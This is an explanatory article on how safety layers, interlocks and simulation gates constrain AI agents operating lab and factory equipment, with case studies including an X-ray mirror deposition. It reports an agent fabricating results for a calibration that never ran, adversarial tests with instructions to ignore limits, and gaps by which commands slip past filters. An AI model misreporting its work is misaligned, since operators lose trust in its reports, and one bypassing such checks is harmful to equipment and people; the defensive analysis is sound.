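# Machine safety checks and process models when AI plans actions on industrial equipment

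## How an agent's command reaches the machine and the material

Laboratories and factories have begun to let AI agents run equipment. An agent is a system that uses a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to produce more text) to choose actions, which it carries out through software tools. When an agent operates a furnace or a drill, each command passes through several pieces of software and hardware before anything moves or heats up. Some of these check the command against the machine's limits, such as a maximum temperature or a requirement that the door be closed, and refuse it if it violates them. Those limits usually don't cover the material inside, so a command can pass every check, run exactly as written and still ruin the product.

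Suppose an agent runs a drying chamber in a factory that presses tablets from granules. The granules arrive damp, and a fan blows heated air over trays of them until they hold about 2% water by weight. Granules much wetter than that stick in the press, and much drier ones make tablets that crumble.

### From the plan to the granules

The agent starts from a request in ordinary language, such as to dry today's batch, and works out a recipe, an ordered list of machine steps with their settings: close the door, start the fan, heat the air to 60 °C, hold for four hours, cool to 30 °C, unlock the door. The 60 °C is a setpoint, the value that a controller has to reach and hold, and it refers to the air at one thermometer. The recipe doesn't include the 2% target. Somebody, or the agent itself, has judged that four hours at 60 °C will produce it, based on something like a drying curve from earlier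 batches, a formula, a simulator or a note in an operator's logbook. Any explicit knowledge of this kind that predicts what a command will do to the material is a process model.

A language model only produces text, so the software around it turns each step into a tool call, a structured message that names a function and supplies its arguments (set air temperature; 60; degrees Celsius). The message then goes to the safety layer, the deterministic software and hardware between the agent and the machine that refuses commands outside set limits, whatever the agent intends. "Deterministic" means that the same command under the same conditions always produces the same result, which can't be guaranteed for a language model. On the dryer, the safety layer might check that the agent has permission to write temperatures, that 60 is between 20 and 80, and that the door is shut. The door check is an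 interlock, a rule in hardware or controller code that blocks an action while a stated condition holds. A command that passes every check is called a valid command.

*Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities* (2026), which covers shared research facilities, advises treating an agent that controls instruments as a fallible operator and never as a safety controller. Written instructions cannot enforce a limit, because the model may misread or misapply them. The paper recommends enforcing travel ranges, speed limits and interlocks in the device's firmware or control software wherever possible, and otherwise in the deterministic code of the agent's tools.

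*Agent-authored deposition recipes for X-ray multilayer mirrors* (2026) describes a working system with roughly this shape, in which an agent runs a machine that deposits thin films. The agent sends its calls to a bridge program, which only forwards them to the server that already controls the hardware. These calls pass through the same interlocks as commands from the human operators' panels, so an interlock that blocks a button on the panel also blocks the agent's equivalent call.

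A valid command goes on to the programmable logic controller (PLC), a rugged industrial computer that runs one program over and over, often many times a second. On each pass it reads its sensors, runs its logic and sets its outputs. The agent's command only changes the setpoint in the PLC's memory from 20 to 60 degrees. On the next pass, the air is 40 degrees below the setpoint, so the program turns the heater fully on. As the air warms, the program reduces the power until the heater supplies only as much heat as the chamber loses. The agent takes no part in these adjustments. A language model may need seconds to answer, which is too slow for many control loops.

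The PLC sends out a small electrical signal, which an actuator turns into a physical effect. Here the actuator is a relay that switches current through a heating element; elsewhere it may be a motor or a valve. The element warms the air, the air warms the granules, and water leaves them as vapour, which the fan carries out. The physical or chemical change in the material, in this case the drying of the granules, is called the process, as distinct from the machine's motions, voltages and temperatures.

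Machine state is what the controller's own sensors and flags show, such as an air temperature of 60 °C, a running fan, a shut door, or step four of six. Process state is the condition of the material and the process. Here, that means how much water the granules still hold, how warm they are inside, and whether those at the bottom of a deep tray have dried at all. This chamber has no sensor for any of that. If someone fills the trays twice as deep as usual, the air temperature, fan speed and clock can all read the same as in a successful run.

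### Three questions about one command

May the machine do this? The safety layer answers before anything happens, from its limits and the machine state.

To confirm that the machine carried out a command, the agent needs evidence from afterwards. The simplest evidence is read-back, which means reading a setting after writing it to check that the controller holds the new value. If the PLC returns 60, the command arrived. But the PLC would also return 60 if the chamber's heating element had burnt out, so the agent also needs the thermometer's record over the four hours.

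Outcome verification means establishing by measurement that the material or product is as intended. For the granules, the usual method is to weigh a sample, heat it until it stops losing weight, and weigh it again. The weight lost is very nearly the weight of the water in the sample.

A yes to one of these questions does not guarantee a yes to the next. With the dead heater, the machine failed to carry out a valid command. The machine did carry out a valid command when the trays were overfilled, but the granules were still wet. A batch can also pass despite a failed heater if the granules were nearly dry when they arrived.

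Zhu and Cai (2026) describe a similar but longer chain in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, a critical review of agents whose outputs change things outside the conversation. The system must interpret the request correctly, and the requester must have the authority to make it. Current conditions must permit each action, and the environment must execute it as assumed. Something must then observe the final state and the important side effects, and failures must trigger containment or recovery. Zhu and Cai note that an agent's fluent explanation verifies none of these links. They find that evaluations of agents mostly measure the two ends of the chain, whether the model picked a plausible action and whether the final state matched a test. For software, the final state is often a database field that a program can query. The dryer's nearest equivalent is a "cycle complete" flag, which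 shows only the machine's state.

### The control system and the safety instrumented system

Plants with serious hazards usually divide their automation into two parts. One part, the control system, runs production and includes the PLC and the operators' screens. It holds setpoints, steps through recipes, records data and raises alarms, and operators adjust it throughout the day.

The safety instrumented system brings the plant to a safe state when a measured condition becomes dangerous. It does not regulate the temperature or follow the recipe. On the dryer it would consist of a second thermometer, a small safety controller and a switch that cuts the heater's supply if the air reaches, say, 95 °C. After it has tripped, the heater normally stays off until a person resets the system. Engineers keep it separate from the control system chiefly so that one fault cannot disable both. IEC 61511,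 an international standard, covers such systems in the process industries. Small machines and laboratory instruments often use a simple thermal cut-out instead.

The safety instrumented system is easy to confuse with the safety layer because both guard against unsafe operation. The safety layer checks commands before they take effect. The safety instrumented system doesn't need access to commands because it responds to the temperature, whether an agent, an operator or a relay with welded contacts raised it. An agent's commands ordinarily go to the control system, with the safety instrumented system as a backup.

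The safety instrumented system also does not protect the batch. If it trips in the second hour, it has worked correctly, but the granules in the chamber are left half-dried.

### The Model Context Protocol

Developers used to write the connection between each agent and each machine by hand. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that the AI company Anthropic introduced in 2024, gives agents a common way to find and use outside tools. A program called an MCP server publishes a list of functions with a description of each. The agent's software, called the client, fetches the list while it is running and calls a function by sending a structured message, so nobody has to train the model on the particular tool.

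On factory equipment, the server relies on existing control logic to do the physical work. *Beyond Formal Semantics for Capabilities and Skills* (Vieira da Silva, Köcher and Gehlhoff, 2025) describes a gateway server that receives the agent's call and triggers this logic over an industrial interface such as OPC UA, a widely used standard for exchanging data with PLCs and similar equipment. MCP does not change the control logic.

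The paper tests this on a laboratory-scale manufacturing system. The model, Claude Sonnet 4, had three tools: one looked up a spindle speed for a given material and drill diameter, one drilled, and one sent a mobile robot to carry the workpiece between stations. In all four test scenarios the model chose suitable tools and supplied correct parameters. When the user asked for a diameter missing from the lookup table, the tool returned an error and the model asked for a supported size. When the user wrote "stainless steel" and the table had only "stainless", the model guessed the match and tried again. These scenarios show that the route works on a small rig, but not how often it would fail in a plant. The paper presents the work as still in progress.

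In the paper by Vieira da Silva and colleagues, a limit on a single function, such as a maximum drill diameter of 50, can be coded as a precondition, so that the function returns an error whenever a call breaks it. A single function cannot check a rule that links several functions, such as one that allows a function to run only after another. The paper puts such rules in the text description and relies on the model to follow them. Only the precondition counts as part of a safety layer, because the model may not follow the text.

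### The Model Hardware Standard

MCP standardises the connection between an agent and a piece of software, but leaves whoever writes the server to define what a heater is and how hot it may get. On 27 August 2026 Anthropic opened a research preview of the Model Hardware Standard (MHS), a shared specification for agents that operate physical devices, which is meant to cover those details. MHS began as a collaboration with the Janelia Research Campus of the Howard Hughes Medical Institute. Common standards for laboratory instruments already existed, notably from the SiLA consortium, but MHS is intended specifically to connect instruments with agents, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s new AI system lets lab machines talk to each other*.

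MHS is built around a standardised driver, the software that translates between a computer's operating system and a device. The driver reduces the device to two commands, read and write. For the dryer, an agent would read the air temperature and write its setpoint. The driver also presents the device in a standard format, so agents and other devices can find it on a network without a purpose-built translator.

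With only read and write operations, an agent would have a list of variables and little idea of what they mean. The driver therefore also stores tags, where the user describes in plain language what isn't clear from the code. Anthropic gives the example of a robot arm's weight, which affects how to move it safely. Such facts are usually recorded in a paper manual or known only from memory. Users can write the tags themselves or let an agent interview them about their equipment. The driver then uses the tags to generate a reference file that lists what the device can measure, what an agent can adjust and which safety limits the system will enforce.

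An agent can reach the driver through MCP, a command line, or code files. Press accounts differ slightly on how the MHS and MCP standards relate. *Anthropic makes first move into physical AI* (Forlini, 2026) describes MHS as built on MCP. *What is Anthropic's MHS and why does it matter for Physical AI* (Shivam) treats MHS as the description of the hardware and MCP as one route to it. Shivam's account fits Anthropic's description better.

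The code files speed up execution because an agent can chain driver commands into a script, which the devices then run without the model reasoning at each step. In one of Anthropic's tests, Claude repeatedly nudged a laser and watched the beam through a camera until it had worked out how the adjustments moved the beam. It then wrote a deterministic script that aligned the laser with a single command. A drying cycle would also suit a script. The model may not be monitoring the script as it runs, so the limits have to apply to every write in it.

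Outsiders cannot easily judge how MHS enforces those limits. TNW's *Anthropic tests a new standard for Claude* gives the example of a vendor who caps, in the MHS file, the speeds and angles at which an AI may move a heavy arm. Strands Agents' *Robots working together*, from a preview participant that is building MHS support into its robotics library, describes devices that declare their bounds, interlocks and emergency stops, with agents operating inside them by default. Digital Trends' *Anthropic previews new standard to streamline AI-to-machine connections* reports that at Carnegie Mellon University, an early user, MHS blocked six induced faults before any hardware moved. That is encouraging, but six is a small number and the article does not name the faults. Digital Trends also noted that Anthropic had published no schema, the formal definition of what an MHS file contains. Without one,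 an outsider cannot tell whether the driver, the device or both refuse a command that exceeds the limits.

Users must apply for access to MHS. Anthropic intends to release the standard as open source after the preview but has set no firm date. In late September, Mint, relaying a report in *Nature*, still described free availability as planned. As of early October 2026, there were no public reports of a release or a revision since the launch. *Physical AI* (2026), a monograph from that month, includes MHS in its glossary as a specification for discovering, describing and running physical devices.

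Zhu and Cai call MHS an interface proposal and point out that a common driver cannot infer accurate limits or guarantee that the tags are complete. They would add units, calibration data, how recent and how certain each sensor value is, and emergency stops that work independently of the model. Anthropic itself reports that Claude's physical reasoning still needs expert oversight. For example, researchers at the biotechnology company Genentech had to explain that errors from foaming samples were not software bugs.

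An MHS file for the dryer could contain an enforced ceiling of 80 °C and a tag with the remark that deep trays dry slowly. The ceiling would stop a command for 90 °C, but the remark would help only if somebody had written it and the agent considered it when it chose a drying time of four hours.

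## What machine-level safety checks can and cannot establish

The dryer's enforced ceiling of 80 °C is one check, and a fuller safety layer has several more, which run in a rough order. The early ones need only the message and some stored settings, while the later ones need readings from the machine, a record of its recent past or a simulation of its next moves.

### The checks in the order a command meets them

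The first machine-level check is whether the agent is allowed to send this kind of command to this device. It requires the caller's identity, usually established by a secret key sent with each call, and a list of what that key allows. On the sputtering machine in *Agent-authored deposition recipes for X-ray multilayer mirrors*, the lowest of three key tiers lets an agent inspect the machine but not start a recipe. Passing the check proves that somebody has granted the access. The check doesn't cover the requested value, so an agent with permission to write dryer temperatures could still request 600 °C.

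The next check compares the form of the message with a schema, a formal description of the fields a message must contain and the type of each. Industrial protocols can be strict about form. In Modbus, a message names a numbered memory location, called a register, and a function code for the operation. *RAG-Based Auto-Configuration for Industrial Fieldbus Devices* (2026) describes software that rejects register addresses outside 1 to 65,534, and all but eight function codes, before it sends anything. A register holds 16 bits, enough for a whole number from 0 to 65,535, and the adapters for AI assistants described in *IndustriConnect* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) check that a value fits. Without that check, poorly written software might drop the excess bits and write 70,000 as 4,464.

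A pass at this stage proves that the controller can read the message, but the controller may interpret it differently from what the agent intended. For example, if the dryer's register holds tenths of a degree and the agent sends 60 to mean 60 °C, the message passes as a valid request for 6 °C.

The range check would catch that slip, because the dryer's lower limit is 20 °C. The check needs a minimum and maximum for each setting, and a pass shows that the value lies within the limits someone specified.

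A sudden jump from 20 to 60 °C can crack a brittle part or make the temperature overshoot, even though both values are inside the allowed range. A step-size check therefore compares the new value with the present one, and a rate check also uses the time of the last change. Passing these checks shows only that a single command is within the limits. If the dryer allows 10 degrees per command and one command every ten minutes, an agent could still take the chamber from 20 to 80 °C in six commands that each pass.

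To stop that, the layer needs a cumulative limit, which requires a history of changes over the past hour or since some starting point. The history should include people's changes as well as the agent's. Otherwise, an operator's increase of 20 degrees doesn't count towards the total. *Narrow and Deep* (Joo and Kim, 2026) describes a layer on an air-handling plant that combines step, hourly and cumulative limits with a waiting time, and checks whether a person has recently written to the plant.

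Interlocks need live readings of machine state, such as the position of a dryer's door. A pass proves only that the controller's flags met the condition at the moment of the check. If someone has taped down the door switch, the flag reads "shut" even when the door is open.

The last check, a simulated dry run, is mainly useful for scripts, where one submission can contain hundreds of operations. The layer runs the script against software stand-ins for the devices, records every operation, and applies the range check to each. This requires a model of how the devices respond to commands, but no model of what happens to the material. A pass proves that the recorded operations stay within limits. This result applies to the real machine only if its devices behave like the stand-ins and the script executes the same instructions in the same order.

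### Why the command alone is not enough

An operator types "Set machine speed to 100 RPM" (revolutions per minute) into a chat interface for a PLC. The machine has a light curtain, a set of light beams across an opening that are blocked when a hand reaches in. While the beams are blocked, the only permitted speed is zero. The same command should therefore be allowed if the curtain is clear and the other safety conditions hold, but denied if the curtain is blocked.

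*The Limit Is in the Input, Not the Model* (Taukoor, Wang and Shankararaman, 2026) turns this example into a short proof. For a command *c* and machine state *s*, the correct verdict is σ(*c*, *s*). A filter that receives only the command is a function *f*(*c*), so it returns the same answer for *c* in every state. If σ(*c*, *s*₁) = allow and σ(*c*, *s*₂) = deny for some command *c* and states *s*₁ and *s*₂, the filter is wrong in one of the two states.

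Random answers don't help. If the filter allows the command with probability *q*, it is right with probability *q* in the first state and 1 − *q* in the second. The expected number of correct answers across the two states is *q* + (1 − *q*) = 1, the same as for a filter that always gives the same answer.

The mathematics is elementary, and Taukoor and colleagues present it as an application of a known limit. It is useful because it distinguishes wrong answers caused by the filter's poor reasoning, which a better language model can fix, from those caused by a decisive fact missing from the filter's input, which it cannot.

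Permission, schema and range checks use only the message and stored settings, so they can reliably refuse only commands that are wrong in every state, such as setting the dryer to 600 °C. The light-curtain case needs an interlock. The proof also applies to any other missing input. For example, if tray depth is missing, no rule that uses only the command and the machine state can judge the granules correctly in both shallow and deep trays.

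### The test with 15 pairs of cases

Taukoor and colleagues tested whether language models use machine state when they receive it. They assembled 15 pairs of cases from a filling station, a mixing tank and a safety door. Each pair combined one command with two states that called for opposite answers. In 12 pairs, the states differed in only one variable. For instance, "Switch the heater on" was acceptable with the tank at 40 °C but not at 92 °C. The filling station's rules came from a real PLC program, and the researchers wrote the other rules.

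Four small open-weight models judged each case in three conditions: with the command alone, with the machine's rules added, and with both the rules and the current state. Each model answered five times, and its most frequent answer counted. A model got credit for a pair only if it allowed the safe case and denied the unsafe one.

| Model (billions of parameters) | Command only | With rules | With rules and state | With the two states exchanged |
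|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small (24) | 0 | 0 | 13 | 14 |
| Qwen 2.5 (14) | 1 | 1 | 11 | 11 |
| Mistral (7) | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 (8) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The three successes without state were luck, because the model had received two identical prompts and its five answers to them varied. For the last column, the researchers swapped the two states within each pair and counted the pairs in which both answers correctly reversed. The results closely match those in the column before it, which indicates that the models were responding to the values and not merely to the presence of extra text. Llama was the exception throughout, and still denied 94% of cases when it had the state.

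Ordinary accuracy scores would have hidden much of this. The full set had 50 cases, 33 unsafe and 17 safe. Given only the command, Mistral Small denied every case and scored 66%, while the 7-billion-parameter Mistral allowed every case and scored 34%. Neither model distinguished safe cases from unsafe ones, although the higher score makes Mistral Small look like the better safety filter.

Giving the models rules without state information did help when the fault was in a command's number itself. With the allowed ranges, the smaller Mistral denied 32 of 35 out-of-range commands, up from 8 without them. Mistral Small denied all 35 with or without the ranges, but the ranges reduced its denials of commands the researchers had labelled harmless from all 49 to 18.

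A simple program that applied the rules directly got all 15 pairs right. Those rules had also defined the correct answers, so the perfect score shows that the supplied information was sufficient but doesn't validate the rules. Nobody ran the commands, even on a simulated machine, and every state value was complete, current and clearly named. The models' scores are weak evidence of how larger models would perform, since larger models may do much better when given the machine state. The proof still applies to larger models when they aren't given the state.

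Taukoor and colleagues conclude that a system should translate a request into a proposed action, read the machine state from a trusted source, check the action against all applicable rules, and only then allow it. Some existing interfaces skip this check, including one they cite that lets a language model change values on a spray-coating machine with no safety check between the model and the controller.

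### Motor checks at a synchrotron

*APEXA* (Tripathi, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent at the Advanced Photon Source, a US synchrotron at Argonne National Laboratory. The synchrotron accelerates electrons around a ring to produce intense X-rays for experiments. The agent mainly processes detector data, but it can also move the motors that position equipment in the beam. It sends motor commands through EPICS, control software common at such facilities.

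Before the EPICS server sends a motor command, it runs five checks in code:

- The target position must lie within the soft limits, which are end positions set in software.
- The motor must not have reached a limit switch, a physical switch near the end of its travel.
- A single move may not cover more than half of the motor's range.
- The speed must lie within set bounds.
- A jog, in which the motor runs continuously until something stops it, may last only so long.

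The limit-switch and move-size checks need live readings from the motor, while the others can work from the command and stored limits. The checks limit the size of each move but not the cumulative total, so two successive moves of 30% would pass where a single move of 60% fails.

In the test, Tripathi and colleagues ran 50 adversarial scenarios with each of four language models, for a total of 200 trials. The scenarios included positions out of range, invalid speeds, runaway jogs and instructions to ignore all limits. The correct outcome was always a refusal with no command sent to the motor. With the five checks active, a dangerous command got through in 0 of 200 trials, compared with 15 of 200 when the same rules existed only as written instructions to the model. Nine of those 15 were large single moves and four were out-of-range targets.

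The comparison is good evidence against relying on instructions, though the 15 comes from a single pass and would probably change if the test were repeated. Tripathi and colleagues state that the zero holds by construction, and anyone can reproduce it without running a language model. It shows that the code refuses the commands it was written to refuse. The motors were simulated. The suite also contained no legitimate moves, so a gate that blocked every command would have scored 0 of 200 too.

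APEXA also guards against a failure that motor limits can't address. The gateway between the model and the tools sometimes dropped a call without reporting it, and the model then described a calibration that had never run, complete with a table of results and file sizes. When the guard detects a reply that contains a tool call but no tool has executed, it withholds the reply and forces a retry. After repeated failures, it reports that nothing was executed. Even a tool that runs may contribute nothing, and Tripathi and colleagues give the example of a fitting program that reports success while returning roughly its starting value.

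### A simulation gate for trapped-ion experiments

The agent in *A hardware-safety-gated system for LLM-written native ARTIQ control code* (Wang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) has more freedom than APEXA's because it writes its own control programs. The programs control an apparatus at Duke University that holds charged atoms in place with electric fields and manipulates them with lasers. ARTIQ is the software that times the lasers, voltages and pulses.

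A filter stands between the agent and ARTIQ. Every call needs an authorization token that is valid only for that call with its exact contents. Tokens from the automatic review work only once. For a script, the review first searches the code for forbidden constructs. The filter then runs the script in a simulator on a separate computer to get a line-by-line record of the hardware operations, including laser frequencies and amplitudes, output voltages and digital pulses. It compares each operation with the limits for that device and blocks the whole script if any value is over its limit.

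The agent needs a token from a person for the most sensitive actions, such as switching off the trap's radio-frequency field, which would dump every ion. It cannot operate some other hardware at all. The filter rejects any script that opens the oxygen gas valve, and the agent has no interface to the oven that supplies atoms.

The dry run can miss errors in a script that chooses its next step based on a measurement. The apparatus counts photons to determine whether an ion is bright or dark, but in the simulator the count is always zero. Suppose a script raises a laser's amplitude whenever the count exceeds ten, and a misplaced decimal point makes the new amplitude far too high. The simulated script never takes that branch, so the excessive value never appears in the record and the range check cannot catch it.

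Simulating every branch soon becomes impractical. Ten yes-or-no measurements give 1,024 possible paths, and twenty give more than a million. If a measurement also decides when a loop ends, the number of paths has no fixed limit. The filter therefore follows only one path, and its result applies only to that path. Its code screen rejects scripts that branch on a measurement in a recognizable way, but may miss the same logic written less directly. The calibration scripts in the study avoided the problem because they fixed all their hardware operations before reading any measurement.

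In tests by Wang and colleagues, the filter approved all 631 realistic calibration scripts in a control set. In a large adversarial campaign, it rejected every script that directly commanded a declared device beyond its limit, including those that exceeded it gradually over a loop. Other adversarial scripts passed, partly through gaps that the researchers list and partly because they deliberately left some protection to the operator. Together, the two results are stronger evidence than the zero reported for APEXA, because a filter that refused everything would have failed the control set.

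Wang and colleagues limit the filter's guarantee to protecting hardware. It does not cover whether an experiment makes sense, so a script can respect every limit and still carry out a meaningless sequence.

### Four levels for an electron microscope

dos Reis and Dravid (2026), in *Schema-Bound LLM Control of Scientific Instrumentation through Model Context Protocol Skills*, place the schema at the bottom of a four-level scheme for electron microscopes. Each of the 30 tools on their server has a schema with types, units and numerical bounds. The stage that holds the sample may tilt from −80° to +80°, and an exposure may last from a thousandth of a second to a minute.

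In a test, an agent was told to tilt the stage to 95 degrees. It called the tool with that value, and the server rejected the call before anything reached the microscope software, returning an error that named the field and the limit of 80. The agent reported the rejection and suggested a tilt within the range.

The second level, above the schema, is hardware interlocks, such as vacuum protection and limit switches on the stage. The third is operator approval for high-risk operations, and the fourth is the facility's policy on who may do what and when. The published system implements only the schema level. A tilt limit of 80° is the same for every sample holder, although holders differ in how far they can safely tilt. The schema doesn't have the information needed to decide whether a tilt is safe for the holder in use.

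The system passed all 120 of its deterministic tests, but none used a microscope. Only 22 of them concern schema validation, and the rest cover areas such as the simulator's outputs and the delivery of calls. Dos Reis and Dravid keep their claims within this evidence. They describe the schema's contribution as "bounded execution at the tool boundary, not safety", and they leave performance on real instruments outside the paper.

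### How the checks fail at their own task

A range check depends on people setting the right limits. In the trapped-ion system, several channels can feed one laser beam, and each may stay below its own limit while their combined power is too high. The filter catches this only if the operator has set a limit for the total. Unlisted devices are another problem, and the paper is inconsistent about how the filter handles them. According to its description of the review, the filter blocks a script that uses an unlisted device and refers it to a person, but according to its table of the filter's boundaries, unlisted channels pass.

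The trapped-ion filter saves time by storing a fingerprint of each approved script and skipping the simulation when the agent resubmits an identical script. If the operator later lowers a limit, the old approval stays in effect until someone cancels it by hand, so a script could run at values that the new limit forbids. The simulator also doesn't reproduce every advanced feature of the device drivers, so the operations it records can differ from what the hardware does.

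An interlock can also fail because it relies on out-of-date information. Suppose the safety layer reads the dryer's door as shut and approves a command to start the heater, but the command takes three seconds to reach the PLC and someone opens the door in the meantime. The heater can then start with the door open, even though the check was correct when it ran. Programmers call this a time-of-check-to-time-of-use race. *Execution-Time Validation of Context-Carrying Action Intents in Industrial Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) treats the delay between checking and executing an industrial command as a case of it. An interlock inside the PLC largely prevents this, because the PLC tests its own state in the same pass through its program that executes the command.

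Even that interlock does not detect a door that someone opens and shuts again before the command arrives. A version number that the controller raises at every change would reveal it. Each command carries the number that was current when the layer approved it, and the controller refuses the command if the numbers don't match. This also causes unnecessary refusals, a problem that *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) discusses for agents that manage computer infrastructure. In the paper's example, an agent wants to release a copy of some data that has passed validation. A routine audit note and a failed validation both raise the version number, although only the failure makes the release unsafe. A version check stops the agent in both cases, whereas a check of only the safety-relevant facts at the moment of release stops it only after the failure. On the dryer, the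 better choice depends on whether a brief opening of the door matters, for instance because somebody may have added a tray.

The state an agent reads can also be out of date without a race condition. On the sputtering machine, alarms stay on the active list until an operator resets it, so an agent that reads the list learns only that an alarm has occurred since the last reset.

Finally, a check has no effect on a command that bypasses it. Wang and colleagues found that a separate software tool could run a file from the agent before the filter had reviewed it. They have left this path open because closing it would slow the agent down, but they plan to remove it later. Other routes exist for good reasons. Joo and Kim's agent can write only through the safety layer, but operators can also change setpoints through the plant's supervisory software. The plant's records include an incident in which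 a series of setpoint changes came from outside the agent's server. A limit in the agent's software would not have applied to those changes, but an interlock in the PLC would have. Taukoor and colleagues would keep such interlocks even when another program has already checked the agent's command against the rules and the current state.

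## Why a valid command can give a bad physical result

A safety layer doesn't predict what a command will do to the material, even if its limits are correct, its readings are current and no command can bypass it. *Agent-authored deposition recipes for X-ray multilayer mirrors* describes a case in which an agent wrote a recipe for an X-ray mirror and a real sputtering machine accepted it and ran it to the end without an alarm. The first two mirrors missed their most important dimension by about 20%.

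### The mirror and the sputtering machine

No single material reflects X-rays well when they strike it head-on. A multilayer mirror gets around this by adding up many weak reflections. It alternates thin layers of a material with heavy atoms and a material with light atoms, and each boundary reflects a little of the beam. At certain angles the reflections reinforce each other. Bragg's condition gives those angles:

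*mλ* = 2*d* sin *θ*

Here *λ* is the wavelength, *θ* is the angle between the beam and the mirror's surface, and *m* is a whole number. The period *d* is the thickness of one pair of layers. A mirror with the wrong period reflects a given wavelength at the wrong angle.

The mirror in this study alternates layers of ruthenium, a heavy metal, with layers of carbon. The target was 30 repeats of a period 6.85 nanometres (millionths of a millimetre) thick, each made up of 1.47 nm of ruthenium (21.5%) and 5.38 nm of carbon. A 19.7 nm adhesion layer of plain ruthenium holds the stack to the glass.

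In sputtering, an electrical discharge turns a thin gas, usually argon, into a plasma containing charged atoms, or ions. The ions hit a plate of the source material and knock atoms off it, some of which settle on the glass. On this machine, a holder carries the glass from the ruthenium source to the carbon source and back, and a shutter opens for a set time at each.

The recipe therefore controls thickness only through time. If a source deposits *r* nanometres per second, opening its shutter for *t* seconds should give a layer *rt* nanometres thick. The rate depends on the source plate, the electrical power, the gas pressure and the distance to the glass, so each laboratory has to measure it on its own machine. The measured rates are the process model here, and the laboratory keeps them in its notebook.

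### How the agent arrived at its recipe

A separate language-model session, which supervised the agent, read the notebook and calculated the deposition rates from mirrors that people had made earlier. It got 0.04711 nm/s for ruthenium, with a spread of 1.5% over four runs, and 0.04030 nm/s for carbon, with a spread of 4.6% over six. The notebook's page of deposition rates left out this pair of materials, and somebody had attached one file of results to the wrong sample.

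The agent received these two rates, the target and the working conditions, but none of the earlier recipes. It divided each thickness by its rate:

- ruthenium: 1.473 nm ÷ 0.04711 nm/s = 31.26 s
- carbon: 5.377 nm ÷ 0.04030 nm/s = 133.43 s

The recipe behind the laboratory's best earlier mirror used 31 and 133 seconds, so the agent's arithmetic agreed with what had worked before.

The agent then wrote the recipe in the machine's language, with one pair of layers inside a loop, and a validator checked the text for errors. The agent's key let it upload, start and abort recipes but not command a valve or power supply directly, and the interlocks stayed in force while a recipe ran. None of these safety checks used a deposition rate. The project had some process rules, including bounds on film thickness and run time, but only as written policy for the operator to apply.

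The researchers judged the mirrors by X-ray reflectivity, measuring how much of an X-ray beam the surface reflected at a range of shallow angles. Peaks appear at the Bragg angles, so their positions give the period, and fitting a calculated curve to the whole measurement gives the thickness of each layer. Before depositing anything, the researchers decided that a mirror would pass if its average period was within 3% of the target. Three earlier mirrors with identical timing had differed by 1.7%, so a much stricter rule would have failed mirrors for ordinary variation.

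Reflectivity results took until the next day because the instrument was outside the laboratory. For a quicker check, the researchers measured a specimen's total thickness on the day of deposition with an optical profiler, which uses light to measure surface height.

### Three failures that raised no alarm

The first session produced nothing, because no plasma formed and both attempts ended in an abort. In the second session, the operator forgot to load the glass. The recipe ran through all its steps on an empty holder, and the machine reported a completed run. The machine has no sensor for glass, so neither the agent nor the safety layer could detect that it was missing. The same-day thickness screen revealed the mistake.

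With glass on the holder, the recipe produced a mirror with an average period of 8.254 nm. A second specimen, made three hours later, came out at 8.191 nm. Both periods were about 20% too long, although the validator had found nothing wrong with the recipe. The same-day screen would not have stopped either specimen, because it held back only those that were too thin. Reflectivity measurements revealed the error and its source. The carbon layers were about 7.0 nm thick, which means that carbon was arriving 30% faster than the rate in the notebook. The ruthenium layers were too thin, at 1.19 nm, which partly offset the excess carbon in the total.

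The adhesion layer was also thinner than intended. The agent had divided the 19.7 nm target by the ruthenium deposition rate to get a deposition time of 418 seconds. That rate came from layers about 1.5 nm thick, and nobody had shown that it held for a layer 13 times thicker. When the researchers let the adhesion layer's thickness vary in the fits, it came out between 13.0 and 13.2 nm in every mirror. They had missed this in their first fits because the fitted value had hit a preset bound or settled on a poor solution.

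The 19.7 nm target may rest on the same mistake. The earlier recipe deposited its adhesion layer for 419 seconds, which at 0.04711 nm/s gives 19.7 nm. If the target came from that calculation, the adhesion layer under the laboratory's best mirror may never have been that thick either.

### The corrected mirrors

The agent received the layer thicknesses from the two failed mirrors and used them to replace its process model. It assumed that each layer lost a few seconds of growth at the start, so the thickness was *r*(*t* − *t*₀). It set *t*₀ to 6.07 s for both materials, raised the carbon rate to 0.05516 nm/s and left the ruthenium rate almost unchanged at 0.04718 nm/s. This gave new times of 103.55 s for carbon and 37.29 s for ruthenium.

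| Mirror | Carbon time (s) | Ruthenium time (s) | Average period (nm) | Difference from target | Ruthenium share | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 133.43 | 31.26 | 8.254 | +20.5% | 14.4% | fail |
| 2 | 133.43 | 31.26 | 8.191 | +19.6% | 14.6% | fail |
| 3 | 103.55 | 37.29 | 6.695 | −2.26% | 19.2% | pass |
| 4 | 103.0 | 43.3 | 6.796 | −0.79% | 20.8% | pass |

The third mirror passed, and its carbon layers grew at a rate within 0.6% of the agent's new value, but its ruthenium layers were still about 13% too thin. The agent had blamed the earlier ruthenium shortfall on lost time at the start of each layer, and that explanation was evidently wrong or incomplete. The first two mirrors could not have distinguished lost time from a slow source, because they used only one opening time per material and either cause would have produced the same thickness. The agent lengthened the ruthenium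 time again for the fourth mirror, which brought the period within 0.8% of the target.

The agent did not correct the adhesion layer because it judged the fitted thickness unreliable. It used its one remaining deposition to make a single ruthenium film. That film measured 12.82 nm after 423.65 seconds, a rate 36% below the notebook's. The result agreed closely with the fitted adhesion layers. The researchers ended the experiments before the agent could test a new adhesion time.

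The improvement from 20% to 2.26% is far larger than the usual variation between runs. The two failed mirrors also differed by no more than 0.8%, which suggests a systematic error that a new rate can fix. The further improvement to 0.79% is less certain, because the third and fourth mirrors differ by about 1.5% and identical timing had earlier produced differences of up to 1.7%. The third mirror would also have failed if judged on its first period alone. Its period rose by 1.9% from bottom to top, while the fourth mirror's fell by 1.6%, and the researchers could not explain either change.

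These results come from one chamber, one pair of materials and four scored specimens, two of which shared a recipe. The researchers planned to deposit a comparison specimen from a recipe a person had written in the current software, but never did, so the study can't show whether the agent did better or worse than a person would have. The 20% error doesn't indicate poor reasoning by the agent, because a person who divided the same thicknesses by the same rates would have got the same times. Oleksiy Penkov, the corresponding author, owns the company that sells the control software and the notebook. The paper discloses this and lists 16 defects found during the runs, many of them in those products.

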